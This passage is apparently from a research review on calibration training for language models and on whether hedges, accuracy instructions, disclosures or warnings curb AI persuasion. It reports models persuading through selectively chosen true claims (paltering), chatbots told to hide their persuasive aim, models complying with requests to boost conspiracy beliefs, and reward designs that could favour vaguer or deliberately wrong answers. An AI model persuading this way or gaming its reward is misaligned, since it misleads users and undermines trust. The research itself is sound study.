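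Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged these into one paragraph with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Training on the merged paragraphs taught Llama to write in that style. In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer. If that probability was 60%, the reward was −0.5, and if it was 5%, the reward was −3.0.

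This reward is the negative of log-loss. Replacing the Brier score with log-loss in RLCR can encourage deliberately wrong answers, because the model chooses which answer it is graded on and can pick one that is sure to be wrong. Here the question is fixed, so a paragraph that points the reader to a wrong answer only lowers the probability of the correct one, which reduces the reward.

After reading the paragraphs, people made forecasts that were about as accurate as those based on text from a version of Llama trained for factual accuracy, but much better calibrated. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the test shows how the text affects someone who relies on it completely. Simulated readers also made better-calibrated forecasts on science and biomedical questions, which the training had not included.

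The training also carried over to biographies. Asked about Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 car designer, the model trained for accuracy wrote without hedging that he was British and had joined Williams in 1981. The calibrated model gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so both models were wrong about his origins, but the calibrated model's answer would have given a reader some warning.

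*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler reader, a listener model that only accepts or rejects an answer. A speaker model answered 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. The listener judged each response with the answer itself blanked out, so it had to rely on tone, details and any stated confidence. The researchers then ranked the responses and trained the speaker to prefer the better ones. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for best, followed by right answers that it rejected and then wrong answers that it accepted.

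OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a hedged right answer above a hedged wrong one. LACIE ranks the hedged wrong answer higher, because it rewards clearly expressed doubt about a wrong answer as much as a convincing right answer. The Model Spec's ranking doesn't show which rewards OpenAI uses in training.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues showed answers from Mistral 7B to five people, who decided whether to accept each one. They left out questions the participants could already answer.

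| Answers shown to people | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before LACIE | 31 of 37 | 32 of 42 |
| After LACIE | 30 of 37 | 17 of 41 |

After the training, people accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. The test was very small, with fewer than 80 answers from each version of the model. Some of the improvement came from the model declining to answer, which it did on about a quarter of questions in a separate automatic test. Declining to answer protects people from wrong answers, but it's a different skill from wording an answer well.

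LACIE also made the model more convincing when it was right. The model gave more details and was sometimes dismissive, as when it explained its answer about the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Without the answer key, the training would reward the model only for getting the listener to accept its answer, much like the reward that Hackenburg and colleagues used to make chatbots more persuasive.

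Later methods, such as RLCR and ConfTuner, have mostly gone back to scoring a stated percentage against an answer key. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, LACIE lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's percentages on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.30, while ConfTuner lowered it to 0.04. The comparison favours ConfTuner, though, because LACIE trains how an answer comes across rather than the accuracy of a percentage. Work on longer texts has also continued, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites LoVeC, which uses reinforcement learning to improve stated confidence in long answers.

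### Claims with no answer key

RLCR, ConfTuner, RL-ARC, LACIE and linguistic calibration all need questions with known answers, so the researchers trained on trivia, mathematics and HotpotQA. Few of the questions in political and moral arguments have known answers. There is no answer key for whether a country should raise its minimum wage, for example, so a reward based on correctness can't be used to train how confident a model should sound about it.

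FUT needs no answer key, but it treats consistent answers as confident ones, whatever makes them consistent. If post-training has taught a model to take the same side of a moral question every time, FUT would treat its opinion as certain. The same thing happens when a prompt tells a model what to argue. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz, the instructions told Claude to argue the false claim that Darwin sailed on HMS Endeavour. If Claude had repeated that claim in ten separate chats, the agreement would have reflected its instructions rather than its knowledge of Darwin.

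One partial solution is to check the factual claims within an argument. When Band and colleagues tested the biographies, they had Claude 2 split each text into separate claims, remove the subjective ones, and check the rest against Wikipedia. The same procedure could check claims about how much a state raised its minimum wage or what a study found about jobs.

However, removing subjective claims before scoring lets a model state them with any amount of confidence without affecting its score. The calibrated model's biography of Byrne expressed doubt about his birthplace and employers but called it "certain" that he had made a profound impact on Formula 1, a claim that a fact-checker would probably drop as subjective. Band and colleagues also found that their training led the model to make vaguer claims, which are more often correct.

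Some political claims are forecasts that people can eventually check, such as a claim that unemployment will rise in the year after a tax cut. But the argument is usually about what would have happened without the tax cut, which nobody can observe.

Checking claims one at a time also misses what an argument leaves out. A chatbot could attach an accurate confidence percentage to every claim it makes in favour of a higher minimum wage and never mention the studies that found job losses.

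## Whether stating uncertainty reduces unwarranted persuasion

Hedging a claim usually makes it less persuasive, which helps only if people would otherwise believe it too strongly. To reduce unwarranted persuasion, stated uncertainty must lower belief in a model's wrong claims more than in its right ones.

### Wording that matches internal confidence

Steyvers and colleagues first had 122 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the models' ordinary explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about their mistakes that readers did not get from the explanations.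 People who thought they knew a subject well judged GPT-3.5's answers on it no better than everyone else did, and both groups had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29.

Another 179 people read answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. They estimated that an answer was more likely to be right when its wording was more certain and when its explanation was longer. The long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had a 54% chance of getting a higher estimate than a wrong one when the explanation was long, and a 57% chance when there was none.

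Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence, and afterwards picked out the cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence, so the result only simulates one. Regular users of such a chatbot might do better, because they would have time to learn that its hedges signal low confidence.

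Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence improved people's estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. People had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell which answers to doubt, but they didn't know what to choose instead. A hedge is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

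### Misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI's confidence is wrong. In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was scripted and was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles the label suited the advice, with high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. On seven the labels were reversed, and on the other five the label was medium.

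The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label was appropriate, but by only 2 points when it wasn't. High-confidence labels on wrong advice led some people to abandon a right answer. The study's index comparing people who gave up a right answer with those who kept it was 0.46 when wrong advice had a high-confidence label and 0.14 when it had a low-confidence label.

Labeling correct advice as low-confidence had a larger effect. A similar index compares people who kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with people who switched to the correct answer. The index was about 0.5 when the advice had a high-confidence label, so most people switched. With a low-confidence label it was about 6, so most people kept their wrong answer.

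The 20-point gain is probably close to the most that labels could achieve, because the system gave high confidence to every right answer and low confidence to every wrong one, which is much more than calibration requires. All participants also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

People also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. Advice labelled high-confidence averaged 2.48, and advice labelled low-confidence averaged 1.87. Whether the label suited the advice made much less difference, with averages of 2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it didn't. Training a model on ratings like these would mostly teach it to sound confident.

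Accurate numbers may not be enough either, because people don't take probabilities at face value. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, gave non-experts predictions from a machine-learning classifier and found that calibrating it was not enough to bring their decisions into line with its predictions. Adjusting the calibrated numbers using prospect theory did help. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, in which they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Neither calibration nor the adjustment changed how much people said they trusted the model. Developers may therefore have to choose between showing the model's calibrated estimate and showing the number that leads to the best decision.

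### Hedges on the right and wrong moves

A chatbot in ordinary use has no answer key for deciding where to hedge. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) therefore compared perfectly placed hedges with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty.

One study used recordings of people working on puzzles with GPT-4.1. The person could see a target pattern, while the model could see 24 similar pieces and had to place the ones the person described. A description such as "the pink spiral piece" might fit two of them. The model usually placed a piece anyway and said it had, often in words as vague as the person's.

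In the experiment, 210 people in Britain read these conversations up to one of the model's moves. They rated how likely the model was to have chosen the right piece and how confident it sounded. They also chose whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the model to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Only 36% of the moves were right.

Each person saw one of five versions. The first had the model's original messages, and the second added a precise description of the piece the model had placed. The third and fourth added hedges to these descriptions. In one, the researchers used the answer key to hedge roughly half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they hedged whenever the model's stated probabilities were spread widely over the pieces. The last version had the original messages and also showed the puzzle board, so people could see the move for themselves.

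| Version | How confident the model sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| With description | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| With description and perfectly placed hedges | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| With description and the model's own hedges | 57 | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, board visible | 83 | 65% | 30% |

With perfectly placed hedges, people accepted 34% of the hedged wrong moves, compared with 59% of the same moves with only a description. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which could easily be due to chance. People also accepted fewer of the wrong moves that had no hedge, 37% instead of 51%.

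The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty had no significant effect. When they appeared on wrong moves, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%. But they also appeared on some right moves, where acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, and people accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge (62% instead of 56%). Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good. The figures suggest this, but the overall difference from the version with descriptions alone was also small enough to be due to chance.

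The model's own hedges were close to random, since 69% of them were on wrong moves and 64% of all the moves were wrong. In this experiment, the model's confidence predicted which moves were wrong no better than chance, although it did somewhat better on the full set of recordings. The experiment therefore compared perfect hedges with nearly useless ones. Hedges from a model that could identify its own errors moderately well would presumably have an effect somewhere in between.

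A further test suggests why the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became less certain when instructions were vaguer. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models often moved their confidence to a look-alike piece instead of dividing it among the candidates. A rule that adds a hedge only when a model is uncertain would miss those confident errors.

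The descriptions reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making the model sound any less confident. Adding perfect hedges to the descriptions reduced acceptance by another 21 points. Detail protects readers when they can check it, as people here could by comparing the described piece with the one they had asked for. Someone who asks a chatbot about the history of a bridge usually has nothing to check the details against, and may find them convincing.

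Participants only judged recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking for an explanation would have led the model to correct its mistakes. Its main lesson is that hedges help when they accompany wrong claims. Training methods such as RLCR should therefore aim for confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, not only for low calibration error.

### How doubt affects checking

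Hedges might also help by making people read more carefully. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI's judgement on whether the behaviour in a scene, presented with a picture and a description, was morally acceptable. Most of the judgements came with reasoning in which the researchers had planted an error. People reported an error 50% of the time when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", 47% of the time when the tone was neutral, and 41% of the time when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious".

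The tone made no detectable difference to how much people agreed with the AI's verdict or trusted it. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict more than people who spotted it, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. So if a confident tone made 7% more people miss the error, average agreement would rise by only about 0.05 points, too little for a study of this size to detect.

Some ways of showing uncertainty seem to make people check an AI's answers less. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with an AI more often when they saw its uncertainty about individual words, but they seemed no better at detecting errors. When people instead saw its uncertainty about relations within the answer, they clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the displayed uncertainty instead of looking for outside evidence.

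### Accurate claims that favour one side

Most of these experiments tested single answers that were right or wrong. A persuader also chooses which claims to make, and expressing the right level of confidence in each claim doesn't limit that choice.

Suppose ten trials have tested a reading scheme for schools. Each trial has a 70% chance of finding a benefit if the scheme works, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Four trials found a benefit and six did not. Each favourable trial multiplies the odds that the scheme works by 7/3, and each unfavourable one divides them by 7/3. Someone who starts at even odds and reads about all ten trials should end with odds of (7/3)⁴ ÷ (7/3)⁶, or about 0.18 to 1, which is a probability of about 16%.

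Suppose a chatbot arguing for the scheme describes only the four favourable trials. It says it is nearly certain what each trial found, and it is right every time, so its claims are almost perfectly calibrated. But a reader who assumes these four trials are all the evidence multiplies the odds that the scheme works by (7/3)⁴, or about 30, and ends up 97% sure that it does.

Training that scores each claim separately would reward this chatbot, unless it also scored the chatbot's confidence in the conclusion, because a calibrated model should give the scheme a 16% chance of working. But for contested policies, there is rarely an established correct conclusion to score against. Adding hedges to the four claims wouldn't help the reader much either, since the claims are true. Knowing that the chatbot was arguing for one side would help more, because the reader could then ask how many trials there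 had been.

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection works. Fact-checking found that 91% of the participants' theories were false. When GPT-4o argued for the theories, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In the quarter of those conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call the use of true statements to create a false impression *paltering*. Paltering would also explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

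Readers are unlikely to notice what an argument leaves out. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people reported an error in 69% of the arguments that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound arguments, so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses. Six AI models used as checkers had the same difficulty, catching between 30% and 68% of the omissions. A prompt written to find omissions caught 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound arguments. These omissions were gaps in moral reasoning. Missing evidence may be even harder to notice, because a reader has to know that the evidence exists.

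### Telling the model to be accurate

Costello and colleagues also tested telling GPT-4o always to use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. When it argued for the conspiracy theories, the instruction reduced the share of its claims that were clearly false from 23% to 6%, and the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against them, belief fell by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction therefore mostly weakened persuasion that the evidence didn't support.

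When instructed to promote the theory, the model refused or argued against it in 15% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. This explains part of the reduction. Where the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the usual size. I estimate that weaker arguments account for about four of the seven points lost and refusals for the other three, although Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction mainly to the refusals. The conversations with and without the instruction came from separate studies, so participants were not randomly assigned between them.

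This kind of instruction offers no protection against someone who wants to mislead, because that person writes the prompt. Developers would have to build the restriction into the model. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. When asked to raise belief in conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Claude had the largest effect of the three, although only 41% of its claims were false, compared with more than 80% for the other two.

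After GPT-4o had promoted a theory to participants, it corrected its false claims in a second conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by 15 points, to slightly below its original level. Outside an experiment, someone would have to notice that the claims were false before they could be corrected.

### Telling people about the persuasion

Another approach is to inform the user without changing the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 people in Britain talk about a policy with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. One group got no notice, a second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order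 to conceal its purpose.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the instructions. The label made no difference because nearly everyone in all three groups already knew that they were talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% falsely remembered one. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. On this evidence, that notice alone does little to limit persuasion in a chat.

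People who saw the instructions said they argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages. They also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly, which gives campaigns a reason to avoid such disclosures or word them vaguely. The notice disclosed the aim, the method and the order to conceal together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Some people may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot was supposed to deceive them.

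A general warning may be enough to reduce persuasion. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a warning of a few sentences before they discussed politics with a chatbot. It said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they "may present information in a biased or selective way". The warning reduced the change in people's views by an average of 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect, and the warnings did not significantly lower trust in AI generally.

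The 48% figure is an average of percentage reductions across topics. In points, the warning reduced the average shift by about 2, compared with a shift of 8.4 among people who saw no warning, a reduction of about a quarter. But the chatbot usually argued against the person's starting view, so regression to the mean probably accounts for some of those 8.4 points. The warning may therefore have removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

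Both notices told people why the chatbot might mislead them, unlike Liao and Sundar's warning icon, which did not reduce trust. Any notice may lose its effect once people see it many times, but neither of the new studies tested this.

### Comparing the measures

The studies measured different outcomes, so the reductions in this table are only roughly comparable. The last column shows whether stating uncertainty also weakened justified persuasion.

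| Measure | Outcome | Reduction | Effect on justified persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly placed hedges (Poelitz and colleagues) | Acceptance of wrong puzzle moves | 42% | Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74% (not significant) |
| Instruction to be accurate (Costello and colleagues) | Rise in belief in a conspiracy theory | 62% | Debunking effect fell from 12.9 to 11.0 points (not significant) |
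| Disclosure of persuasive intent (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Change in support for a policy | 50% | Not tested |
| Brief warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Change in political views | 24% to 48% | Not tested |

The disclosure and the warning apply to everything the chatbot argues, so they may weaken good arguments as much as bad ones. On political questions with no agreed correct answer, researchers can't easily tell good arguments from bad. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. If a warning halved the effect of an AI debunking a conspiracy theory, people would end up with less accurate beliefs than they would have without the warning. But when a chatbot argues for one side, like the one with the reading scheme, people have good reason to discount what it says, even if every claim is true.

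None of these experiments tested how calibration training affects persuasion. Fregosi and colleagues scripted the AI's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues prompted for it, and Poelitz and colleagues added hedges to recorded messages. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' small experiment with LACIE came closest, but that model was answering trivia questions, not arguing for a position. To test the effect directly, researchers could have the same model argue for true and false claims before and after calibration training, and measure how far people's beliefs moved in each case. They would also need to check whether the model still hedges when prompted to persuade, since Liu and colleagues told Claude to leave out disclaimers in their quiz, and a campaign could do the same.
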